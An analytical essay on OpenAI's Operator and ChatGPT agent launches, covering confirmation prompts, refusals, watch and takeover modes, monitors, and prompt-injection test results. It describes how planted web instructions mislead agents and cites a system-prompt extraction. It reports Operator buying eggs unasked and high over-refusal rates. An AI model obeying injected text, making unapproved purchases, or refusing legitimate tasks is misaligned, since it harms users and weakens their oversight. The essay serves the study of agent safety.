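# OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent launches as a test of iterative deployment

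## What did OpenAI launch in 2025, and what does iterative deployment mean?

In 2025 OpenAI launched two AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions for its user, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. Operator came out on 23 January and worked in a web browser. ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. It combined Operator's browser with several other tools and soon replaced Operator.

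OpenAI released Operator under a doctrine it calls iterative deployment. Under this doctrine, a developer should release AI systems in steps, so that it can learn about safety from real use and society has time to adapt. The July launch of ChatGPT agent fits this doctrine less well, because OpenAI released it to a wider public from the start and put a large set of safeguards against biological misuse in place beforehand. Iterative deployment may have been maturing, or OpenAI may have been replacing it with approval before release, under which a system is released only after it passes certain tests and certain protections are ready.

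### The two products

At first, only US subscribers to Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive individual plan, could use Operator, on a website separate from ChatGPT. *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a research preview, meaning an early release to a limited group that the company acknowledges is unfinished and intends to learn from. OpenAI wrote that it was "starting small" and would extend Operator to the cheaper Plus plan and to business customers, and build it into ChatGPT, once it felt confident about safety and usability at scale. It intended Operator for mundane tasks like filling out forms, ordering groceries or booking a campsite.

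Operator ran on a model called the Computer-Using Agent (CUA). It combined the ability of an earlier model, GPT-4o, to interpret images with reasoning that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports CUA's success rates at launch. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks across a whole desktop computer, CUA succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which imitates online shops and forums, it succeeded 58.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for people. On a set of mostly simple tasks on live websites, it succeeded 87% of the time.

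OpenAI also published a handful of trials, in which CUA entered a shopping list into a to-do app ten times out of ten but found a suitable townhouse on a property site only three times out of ten. A search for a London concert hall worked in eight of ten attempts when the prompt specified the hours and mentioned the site's filters, but in only three of ten when it left those hints out. Agents have improved a lot since then, but these results are why OpenAI expected the product it was releasing to make mistakes.

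ChatGPT agent started with a broader audience than Operator. OpenAI opened it to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers within days and promised it to Enterprise and Education customers within weeks, though people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Pro users got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40. The agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a second browser that handled pages as text, a terminal for running typed commands and code, and connectors, which let ChatGPT read from apps such as Gmail. It also absorbed deep research, an earlier OpenAI feature that searches many web pages and writes a report. All of these ran on one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file through the browser, process it in the terminal and view the result in the browser.

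OpenAI joined the tools partly because it noticed that many of the requests users gave Operator were better suited to deep research. It learned this from deployment, but the lesson was about what people wanted from the product and had little to do with safety.

Letting an agent both read a user's inbox and visit unfamiliar websites adds risk, because a malicious site could trick it into leaking private data. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's even with stronger controls, partly because of its tools and partly because of its larger audience. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure dangerous capabilities and decide on safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe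 biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

### How a computer-using agent buys a pair of shoes

Most programs that act on websites use an API, an interface that a site's owner provides for other software. CUA instead receives screenshots and sends back mouse movements and keystrokes, so in principle it can use any site that a person can, even if the site has no API.

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a system's risks, tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants new shoes. It separates the task, the user's goal of buying shoes, from the actions that lead there: searching for shoes, going to the shop's checkout page and completing the purchase.

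The agent works in a loop, taking one action per turn. The system takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's context, the information the model works from. The model then writes out a chain of reasoning about what to do, based on this screenshot and on earlier screenshots and actions. If the page shows a search box, for example, the model may decide to click on it and type the kind of shoe and the size. The model issues the click or keystrokes, the browser responds, and a new screenshot starts the loop again. If a pop-up has covered the page, the model can see it in the new screenshot and close it before continuing. The loop runs until the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

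CUA works from pictures of the screen, so it can misread text that an ordinary program would handle perfectly. When OpenAI's tests required it to copy a long random string, such as a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it made errors. A size or a price is much easier to read than a wallet address.

Operator can search for the wrong shoe or put it in the basket without leaving anyone worse off, but two steps near the end of a purchase require the user's involvement. If the shop requires a password or card details, Operator should ask the user to take over the browser and type them. In this takeover mode, it does not take screenshots of what the user enters. Operator should also ask before it places the order, because doing so spends money and causes a parcel to be sent. OpenAI calls for this confirmation before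 the agent finalizes any action that affects "the state of the world", which includes sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

OpenAI decided which actions needed a safeguard by considering how much a mistake could harm the user or others and how easily someone could undo it. Ordering the wrong shoes, for example, is annoying, but the buyer can usually return them. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky and barred the agent from helping with it at all.

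The shoe purchase can go wrong in three ways, which OpenAI sorted by who or what is at fault. The user may ask for something harmful, such as an illegal product instead of the shoes. The model may make a mistake and order the wrong pair. Or the website may be hostile. It could contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in a web page, email or file to make the agent act against its user's wishes. For example, a fake product review might include instructions for any AI agent to buy a different item or paste the user's home address into a form. A human shopper would dismiss these instructions, but the model receives the user's request and the page's text as parts of the same input and must work out which words to obey. The possible losses grew with ChatGPT agent because a successful injection could reach a connected inbox or any site where the user had logged in.

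OpenAI searched for these failures before launch through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Its own staff first tested a version of Operator that had no safeguards, and were told to step in before it could do any real harm. After adding some protections, OpenAI gave access to outside testers in twenty countries. Because Operator worked on the live internet, the company told these testers to avoid tasks that might hurt someone, and some of them built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate their attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that testing within these limits might miss the worst cases, and gave this as a reason for first releasing Operator to a small group whose use it could watch closely. The argument for iterative deployment on a small scale is that tests safe enough to run will miss some dangers, and watching a few real users may reveal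 some of them.

Much of the published evidence about both agents consists of recall and precision figures. Recall is the share of cases needing a response that got one, and precision is the share of responses that were warranted. Suppose a monitor, a separate model that checks what the agent encounters, examines 1,000 web pages, 50 of which contain a prompt injection. It raises 60 alarms, 45 of them correct. Its recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%. A developer can usually raise recall by making the monitor more sensitive, though this lowers precision somewhat. For an agent this is often a good trade, because a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time and a missed attack may do far more harm. But people who face needless warnings all day are likely to stop reading them, so recall alone is not enough to judge a safeguard. OpenAI's headline figure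 for Operator's confirmation prompts was for recall, with no precision figure alongside it.

### The doctrine and where it came from

The fullest text on iterative deployment is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, between the two launches. It gives three purposes for releasing systems: to improve OpenAI's understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Only the first is about a developer learning to build safer systems. OpenAI had already argued for the second in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which held that a gradual transition would let people and institutions see what was happening and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. The third would be a reason to release a product even if nobody learned anything from it.

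Iterative deployment rests on the premise that AI progresses gradually. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, to arrive in one sudden jump. A developer who expects a jump can do little except practice for it by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, each system is similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over, and the company could conclude that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If progress does jump, lessons from the last system may mislead developers. OpenAI partly acknowledged this, writing that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It cited its caution over the language model GPT-2 as an example of its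 old thinking, but its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disputes that account, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

The practice began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed course and adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions so that people could study each one. The versions grew from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI widened the group of users in steps instead of releasing larger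 versions. It kept the model on its own servers and gave developers and researchers access through an API, beginning with a private beta, so it could cut off anyone who misused the model. In November 2022, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview and called it the latest step in its iterative deployment. In March 2023, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) described the addition of a web browser, a tool for running code and plugins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. A small number of developers and Plus subscribers got them first. The browser could fetch pages but could not submit forms, and the code tool had no internet access. Red teamers had already found that plugins without safeguards would allow prompt injection and fraudulent email.

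Operator was the next step in a fairly orderly sequence. OpenAI's 2023 browsing tool could have found a pair of shoes and compared prices, but OpenAI had deliberately excluded transactions. Operator added them in 2025, with confirmation prompts, for a small group of users.

OpenAI's doctrine has always combined testing before release with learning afterwards, though the balance between them may have shifted. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) begins with risk analysis before deployment, using safety evaluations and red teaming, followed by release to small initial groups of users, pilot studies, monitoring of use, and reviews after the fact. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and also that there is a limit to what it can learn in a lab.

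OpenAI still endorses iterative deployment, at least in words. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called it one of the most important things the company had figured out. He also wrote that it was not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company would err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints as evidence came in.

### How to tell maturing from replacement

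If iterative deployment was maturing in 2025, releases should still start small, real use should change particular safeguards, and limits should loosen only after evidence that this is safe. OpenAI's earlier releases include examples of this. Before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, a survey by its partners at Cornell University found that people gave that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the version already in circulation. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the model. GPT-3 is an even closer example, because OpenAI learned from use that its original guess about the danger was off. It had worried about long pieces of political disinformation, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study with real customers then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations. Meanwhile,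 people were misusing GPT-3 in ways the company had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products.

ChatGPT agent came with several restrictions that could go through the same process. At launch, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker could not extract what the system remembered about a user. It limited the terminal's network access to fetching images and certain datasets. On sensitive sites, it kept watch mode, which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The company wrote that it might revisit all three, but it mentioned what it would learn from deployment only for watch mode. If the maturing account is right, each later relaxation should be based on some finding from use.

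If approval before release had replaced iterative deployment, the decision to launch would depend on tests and safeguards that OpenAI completed before the first customer used the product. A bad test result could delay or change the product. What users did after launch could still lead to minor patches, but it would play no part in the argument that the product was safe enough to release. OpenAI would also have less reason to start with a small group of users, because that argument would not depend on observing them.

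The existence of tests before release doesn't help in choosing between the two accounts, because OpenAI ran them throughout. Even Operator had to meet a formal standard in January, when OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. The larger audience in July is ambiguous too. Six months of Operator may have taught OpenAI enough to justify it, or the company may have stopped regarding a small start as a safeguard. The order of events and the reasons OpenAI gave at the time are more informative. For example, it matters whether a restriction loosened after a published finding or only after a new model with better test scores.

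Outsiders can answer that only in part. OpenAI left specific attacks and the resulting fixes out of the ChatGPT agent system card to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the public wouldn't see some of what OpenAI learned, if it learned anything. A lack of reported lessons is therefore weaker evidence for replacement than it may seem.

The answer may also differ by risk. Wrong purchases are common, easy to notice and mostly cheap to correct, so a company can learn about them from its customers, but it shouldn't rely on customers to reveal biological weapons risks. OpenAI's March 2025 statement already said that some future models might carry unacceptable risks, and that it might then limit them to constrained environments or trusted users, or release only the tools an AI had developed rather than the AI itself. By September 2026 OpenAI had gone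 further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run with reinforcement learning, well before any release. OpenAI may well have kept learning from users about confirmation prompts and watch mode while settling the biological question in advance.

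## When did the agents hand control back to the user?

OpenAI built four controls into Operator and kept them in ChatGPT agent. The agents ask before completing a consequential action (a confirmation prompt), decline some lawful but high-stakes tasks (a proactive refusal), stop when the user looks away from a sensitive site (watch mode), and have the user type in passwords and card numbers (takeover mode). OpenAI published fairly detailed figures on how often the agents asked and refused. The evidence on whether people respond usefully when an agent asks is less encouraging.

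### Which actions needed a safeguard

OpenAI grades tasks and actions by severity and reversibility, with roughly four levels of restriction. The agent can take some steps freely, such as searching for shoes. It should ask before others, such as paying or sending an email. The user has to keep watching on sites where a mistake could do more damage, mainly email and financial services. The agent should decline the most restricted tasks, including bank transfers and decisions on job applications, even though they are legal.

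The severity of a mistake doesn't depend only on whether it can be reversed. Nobody can unsend an email, but most misdirected emails do little harm. A medication reminder with the wrong date takes seconds to fix, but it can do serious harm if the patient doesn't notice the error in time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which proposes a general safety framework for these systems, argues that developers should explicitly assign a kind of oversight to each of payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outgoing messages, though not necessarily the same kind for all of them. OpenAI's policy did something similar for 20 categories of risky action.

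OpenAI also ran the model without any of these safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

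With a sample of only 100, this result is consistent with a true rate of serious errors from about 2% to 11%. If the rate was 5%, someone who gave the unprotected model one task a day would encounter a serious error about every three weeks. OpenAI wrote that confirmation prompts reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%.

### Confirmation prompts

Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI placed ahead of the user's request, specified when Operator should ask the user before acting. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy within days of the launch, and *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduced parts of it. Operator had to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, which included purchases, deletions, appointments, messages and moving files. It was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps, such as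 adding items to a cart.

The model decided when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI trained it to do so, and the system prompt reinforced the training. A conventional program can block a "make payment" function until the user approves it. This is much harder with an agent that works by clicking on pictures of web pages, because the browser handles a click on "Place order" like any other click. Recognizing that a click will spend money requires understanding the page, and Operator relied for this on the same model that might be making the mistake.

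Relying on the model became riskier in March 2025, when OpenAI offered CUA to outside developers through its API. Developers could change the system message, which made it easier to bypass the model's restrictions. OpenAI had testers look for sensitive tasks where the model failed to ask for confirmation. It concluded that the existing safeguards helped but did not rule out mistakes or misuse, and recommended that developers supervise the model carefully.

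The simplest failure is that the agent doesn't ask before acting. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described one case in a column that the NZ Herald republished. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, but never told it to buy anything. Fowler logged it in to some grocery services and walked away. A few minutes later, Fowler's credit card app reported a purchase. Operator had bought eggs on Instacart for $13.19, more than twice the price of some it had already found on another site, though that site had a $20 minimum order. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

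OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. It said it had begun tightening the requirements for transactions and was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

### How often did the agents ask?

Before launch, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks across the 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Later versions scored about the same. In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model inside Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported a confirmation rate of 94%, up from 92%. Two months later, in the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI put the same two versions at 92.1% and 90.8%, and ChatGPT agent at 91.0%. It called the 91.0% an underestimate because the test had wrongly scored many confirmations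 as misses. Differences this small probably reflect changes in the test as much as changes in the models.

Even if the agent asks before 92% of consequential actions, it is more likely to miss a prompt when a task involves several of them. For example, arranging a work trip might require five: booking a flight, booking a hotel, reserving a table, emailing a colleague and moving an appointment. If the agent asks before each action with probability 0.92, and misses are independent, the probability that it asks all five times is 0.92⁵, or about 0.66. The chance that it skips at least one prompt is therefore about 34%.

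The misses probably aren't independent. An agent that fails to recognize the final button on a travel site will likely fail again the next time it encounters that button, so misses would cluster in certain tasks. In the extreme case, where the agent either asks every time during a task or never asks, only 8% of five-action tasks would contain a missed prompt, but each of those would contain five. The average is 0.4 missed prompts per task whether or not the misses cluster. The 92% is also an average over 20 categories, so the agent could miss prompts much more often in a task made up entirely of actions from a weak category.

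Skipping a confirmation prompt does harm only when the action is wrong. If serious errors occur in 5% of tasks and the agent independently skips 8% of prompts, both would happen in about one task in 250. The overlap could be higher because a single misunderstanding can cause both. For example, a model that wrongly believes the user told it to buy eggs has less reason to ask before buying them.

Some missed prompts also matter more than others. Failing to ask before a payment is much worse than failing to ask before moving a calendar entry. OpenAI reported separate rates for some of ChatGPT agent's critical actions. The agent asked 100% of the time before editing permissions (on a shared document, for example) and before completing financial transactions, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. At 99.9%, the chance of missing at least one prompt across five such messages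 is about 0.5%.

These figures are far more reassuring than the overall average, but their reliability depends on how many cases OpenAI tested, which it didn't report. If it tested 100 financial transactions, for example, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

OpenAI's attention to payments may be an example of learning from deployment. After the egg purchase, it promised stricter confirmations for transactions. In May it reported that Operator "now" confirmed every financial transaction in its test set, and in July it measured critical actions separately. OpenAI didn't publicly connect these steps to the incident, and it may already have been working on the problem. Still, this is roughly how a research preview is meant to work. A failure cost one early user $31, and later versions scored perfectly on that kind of action before the product reached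 a wider public.

### Proactive refusals

For some tasks, OpenAI decided that asking the user for confirmation wasn't enough. Operator should decline to move money between bank accounts or make high-stakes decisions, even for a well-meaning user who is entitled to do these things. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these tasks, just as it trained it to ask for confirmation on others. OpenAI also blocked certain websites to prevent harmful or illicit activity, but those blocks would not stop a transfer at an ordinary bank. The system prompt also excluded alcohol, cigarettes, gambling and song lyrics. The ban on lyrics surprised Willison, who guessed that OpenAI was worried about lawsuits from the music industry.

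The agents sometimes went ahead with tasks they should have refused. Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a synthetic test set. On high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, OpenAI later reported refusal rates of 92% for the GPT-4o version, 98% for the o3 version and 89% for ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent, which had the widest audience, therefore went ahead with 11% of these tasks, compared with 2% for the o3 version it replaced. A transfer that wasn't refused should still have triggered a confirmation prompt, and watch mode should have been on at the bank's site. But refusals were meant to avoid depending on the user's approval, and a lower refusal rate brings back some of that dependence.

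The model can also refuse requests it should accept. On a test set OpenAI had developed for ChatGPT, Operator wrongly refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately tuned the first release to be especially cautious. In the May addendum, OpenAI reported that wrongful refusals on a different test, designed for agents' tasks, fell from 30% to 13% with the switch to o3.

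Under iterative deployment, developers should start strict and loosen later, but their reason for loosening matters too. Between the GPT-4o and o3 versions, wrongful refusals fell while correct refusals of financial tasks rose. Loosening a rule would normally reduce both, so the more likely explanation is that the newer model was better at telling which requests to refuse. OpenAI's figures don't show whether user feedback contributed to this improvement.

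### Watch mode

Software outside the model enforced watch mode. When the user went idle or left, the task paused and a warning let them keep it paused or monitor it. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Because this control didn't depend on the model noticing a problem, it could still work after a prompt injection had misled the model.

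Watch mode's first weakness is that it didn't cover every sensitive site. Fowler walked away while Operator was on Instacart, and it carried on to the checkout, so a grocery site with a saved credit card evidently didn't count as sensitive. The second weakness is that software can detect an open page and a moving mouse, but it can't detect whether the user is paying attention. Watch mode also removes much of the reason to have an agent, since the user has to watch it do the chore.

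OpenAI published no figures on how many mistakes people catch in watch mode. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test. It studied web designs that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one of these designs, like a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item added to the shopping cart. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could approve Operator's actions by letting a recording run, or object by skipping it.

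People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when supervising than when working alone. For example, the share who avoided the ticked consent box rose from 33% to 80%. Everyone avoided four others in both conditions, and supervisors did worse on the remaining two. Each rate is rough because it comes from only about a dozen people.

Not all of this was due to the supervision. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five. They avoided a confusingly worded checkbox 82% of the time, but a page that falsely implied they needed an account only 25% of the time. Operator had correctly identified when a human needed to decide, but the supervisors often decided wrongly. They still did better than people working alone on four of the five.

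Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported seeing no trick in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing things as the screen changed.

### Takeover mode

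Operator should also hand over the browser when it encounters a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to prove that a visitor is human), as it should for passwords and payment details, and the user can take control at any other time. The model has to recognize when it needs the user. Once the user has control, the system stops recording and, according to OpenAI, does not collect what the user enters. This keeps the password out of OpenAI's records and hidden from the model, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it.

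However, the account itself remains exposed. After checking the password at login, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the site treats whoever is using that browser as the account's owner. When the user hands control back, the agent doesn't know the password, but the browser is already logged in, so the agent can read old messages, change a delivery address or spend money. Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, which should lead to another takeover, but many ordinary purchases don't require it.

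In the egg purchase, for example, Operator never asked Fowler for a card number because Instacart already had one. Fowler had logged in so that Operator could compare prices, and only later realized that this also gave it access to every card saved with those services. Takeover mode worked as designed but did not prevent the purchase.

Operator's settings included a button that logged it out of every site at once, which suggests that it could stay logged in after finishing a task. A user could press the button after each task but would then have to log in again for the next one. That would add to the constant pauses for information, which Fowler already considered one of Operator's biggest limitations.

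### Do people notice the error when an agent asks?

A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent asks for it and the user then spots the error, so OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut risk by about 90% implies that users rarely miss a mistake. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users must spot about 98% of the mistakes they are shown (0.90 divided by 0.92) to achieve that reduction. Even if the agent asked before every serious mistake, users would have to catch nine in ten.

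The largest experiment on whether users catch dangerous requests is reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading requests that have always been harmless.

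In real use, Anthropic's customers approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. This is weaker evidence, since most of the requests were probably fine.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to Operator. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, as OpenAI later did with its own auto-review. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Judging a line of code is also harder than deciding whether to buy a pair of shoes for $80. Operator was supposed to ask only before the final step, so its users should have seen far fewer prompts than programmers do.

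Other studies of programmers help explain why approval becomes automatic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something.

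People also check an agent's work less after it has done well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom checked the system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. They then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that caused visible failures. When flawed code looked plausible and passed the available checks, they often missed the flaw but remained confident in their judgment. This is a problem for confirmation prompts, because as agents improve, a larger share of the actions users are asked to approve will be fine, and users will have less reason to read the next prompt.

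A user also can't catch an error that the confirmation prompt doesn't show. Operator's model wrote its own short confirmation messages, for example that it had selected all the emails under a certain label and was about to delete them. If the model misread the screen, its message could repeat the mistake. Operator reported the price of Fowler's eggs as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. If it had asked for approval first, it might well have given the wrong amount.

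*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports something similar with Magentic-UI, a browser agent that asks for approval before irreversible actions. One participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. Participants also had the agent work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

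If people are poor at catching agents' bad actions, it may be better to reduce how many they encounter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four different arrangements. The arrangement affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct a visible one. Plan-based arrangements had lower rates of problematic actions.

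But even an imperfect check can prevent a good deal of irreversible harm, and there is decent evidence for this from a setting closer to Operator's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved 94% of the required actions but only 40% of the others, so they were clearly reading the prompts.

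They most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight (88%), which was among the least harmful actions. Without that call, the approval rate for unrequested actions drops to about a third. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling, but 35% approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, the kind of irreversible step that a prompt should prevent. The session took about eleven minutes, too short for the fatigue that Anthropic observed.

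If the agent asks 92% of the time and people stop 60% of the bad actions, as they did in Yan's study, confirmations would prevent about 55% of the harm. If people stop only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the figure falls to about 13%. Operator's figure was probably closer to 55%, since its users were spending their own money and the prompts were fairly rare. That is well below 90%, but stopping half of serious errors is still worth a few seconds of the user's time.

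OpenAI's choice to ask only at the final step looks sensible, because people seem to engage more with an occasional question about something they care about. Anthropic's customers rejected just 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposed, though some no doubt simply wanted a different plan. The case for refusing bank transfers outright is also stronger if tired users will approve some that should never happen.

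OpenAI could have used the Operator preview to learn how much of this applied to its own users, by measuring how often they declined a prompt and whether they declined less often as they got used to the agent. Its system cards report how often the agents prompted users, but not how users responded.

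## How well did the agents resist instructions hidden in web pages?

Unlike an accidental wrong purchase, a prompt injection is deliberate, and the attacker can keep rewriting it until it works. OpenAI tested how often its agents' models followed such instructions without a monitor or an attentive user to stop them. The final Operator model did so in 23% of one set of scenarios. Six months later, ChatGPT agent scored below the newest version of Operator on two of three comparable tests. OpenAI's 2026 models resist these attacks far better, and the company largely credits an AI attacker that it trained to break them.

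### Why an agent can't just ignore the page

Hidden instructions resemble an older attack, in which someone types a command into a form on a carelessly built website and the site's database runs it. Programmers usually prevent this by sending the database its commands separately from whatever visitors type. That fix isn't available for a language model because it receives the user's request and the attacker's text as the same kind of tokens (small pieces of text), according to teaching slides from UT Austin.

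OpenAI can tell the model which text to trust, but this gives only limited protection. Operator's system prompt, in the copy that Willison (2025) quoted, instructed it to ignore any instructions on screen and to check with the user before following any from emails or websites. No shopping agent could obey that literally, because buying something online involves following on-screen instructions, such as to pick a delivery date or re-enter a phone number after an error. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's goal, and a competent attacker will write one that seems to serve it.

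A misled agent does the most damage when it has access to something valuable. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says an attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability an attacker could misuse. An agent that reads a hostile page but has no access to the user's accounts can do little worse than give a wrong answer. Operator had both a source and a sink, because it could read almost any page on the web while logged in to the user's accounts.

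Adding tools to an agent can give an attacker more ways to pair an untrusted source with a dangerous capability. Two of each make four possible pairs, and five of each make 25. An email connector adds to both, because an inbox holds messages from strangers as well as the user's private data. The potential harm was also greater when developers used CUA outside a browser. OpenAI warned in March 2025 that a successful attack there might reach the computer's operating system.

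### Training, a monitor and the user

OpenAI trained Operator's model to recognize planted instructions and continue with the user's task. As a second defense, a monitor checked the screen and paused the task when it flagged a possible injection. The user could then keep the task paused or mark the screen as safe and resume. OpenAI also used automated systems and human reviewers to look for suspicious patterns, and said it could add these to the monitor within hours.

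The user was the last defense against injected instructions. Confirmation prompts and watch mode were mainly meant to catch the model's own mistakes, but OpenAI noted that they would also act as "speed bumps" for attackers. For example, an agent following an injected instruction might still ask the user before sending an email.

Asking the user for confirmation has a weakness, visible in an example OpenAI published as a success. A user asked Operator to check their email, and one message told the agent to complete a survey. Operator stopped and asked whether it should go ahead, but it described the survey as something the user had asked it to complete, when the user had only asked it to check email. A user reading quickly could easily have said yes.

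### What Operator's tests found

Before launch, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which a prompt injection had fooled an earlier version of the model. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%, or about seven scenarios.

The 23% failure rate is hard to interpret as a rate for real use. OpenAI chose scenarios in which attacks had worked before, so they were harder than a typical web page. But OpenAI already knew about these attacks, and a new one might succeed more often. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the scenarios by hand, they found only one that was truly concerning, and the monitor caught it.

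OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. It caught all but one, a recall of 99%, and Operator resisted the borderline attempt that the monitor missed. Its precision was 90%. In a separate test on 13,704 harmless screens from Operator's normal operation, the monitor raised 46 false alarms, or about one for every 300 screens.

These are good results, but the monitor's recall was only 79% before a red-teaming session turned up new attacks, so it had been missing about one attack in five. OpenAI then raised recall to 99% in one day, which is impressively fast. For attacks that OpenAI hasn't seen yet, 79% is probably the better estimate of the monitor's recall.

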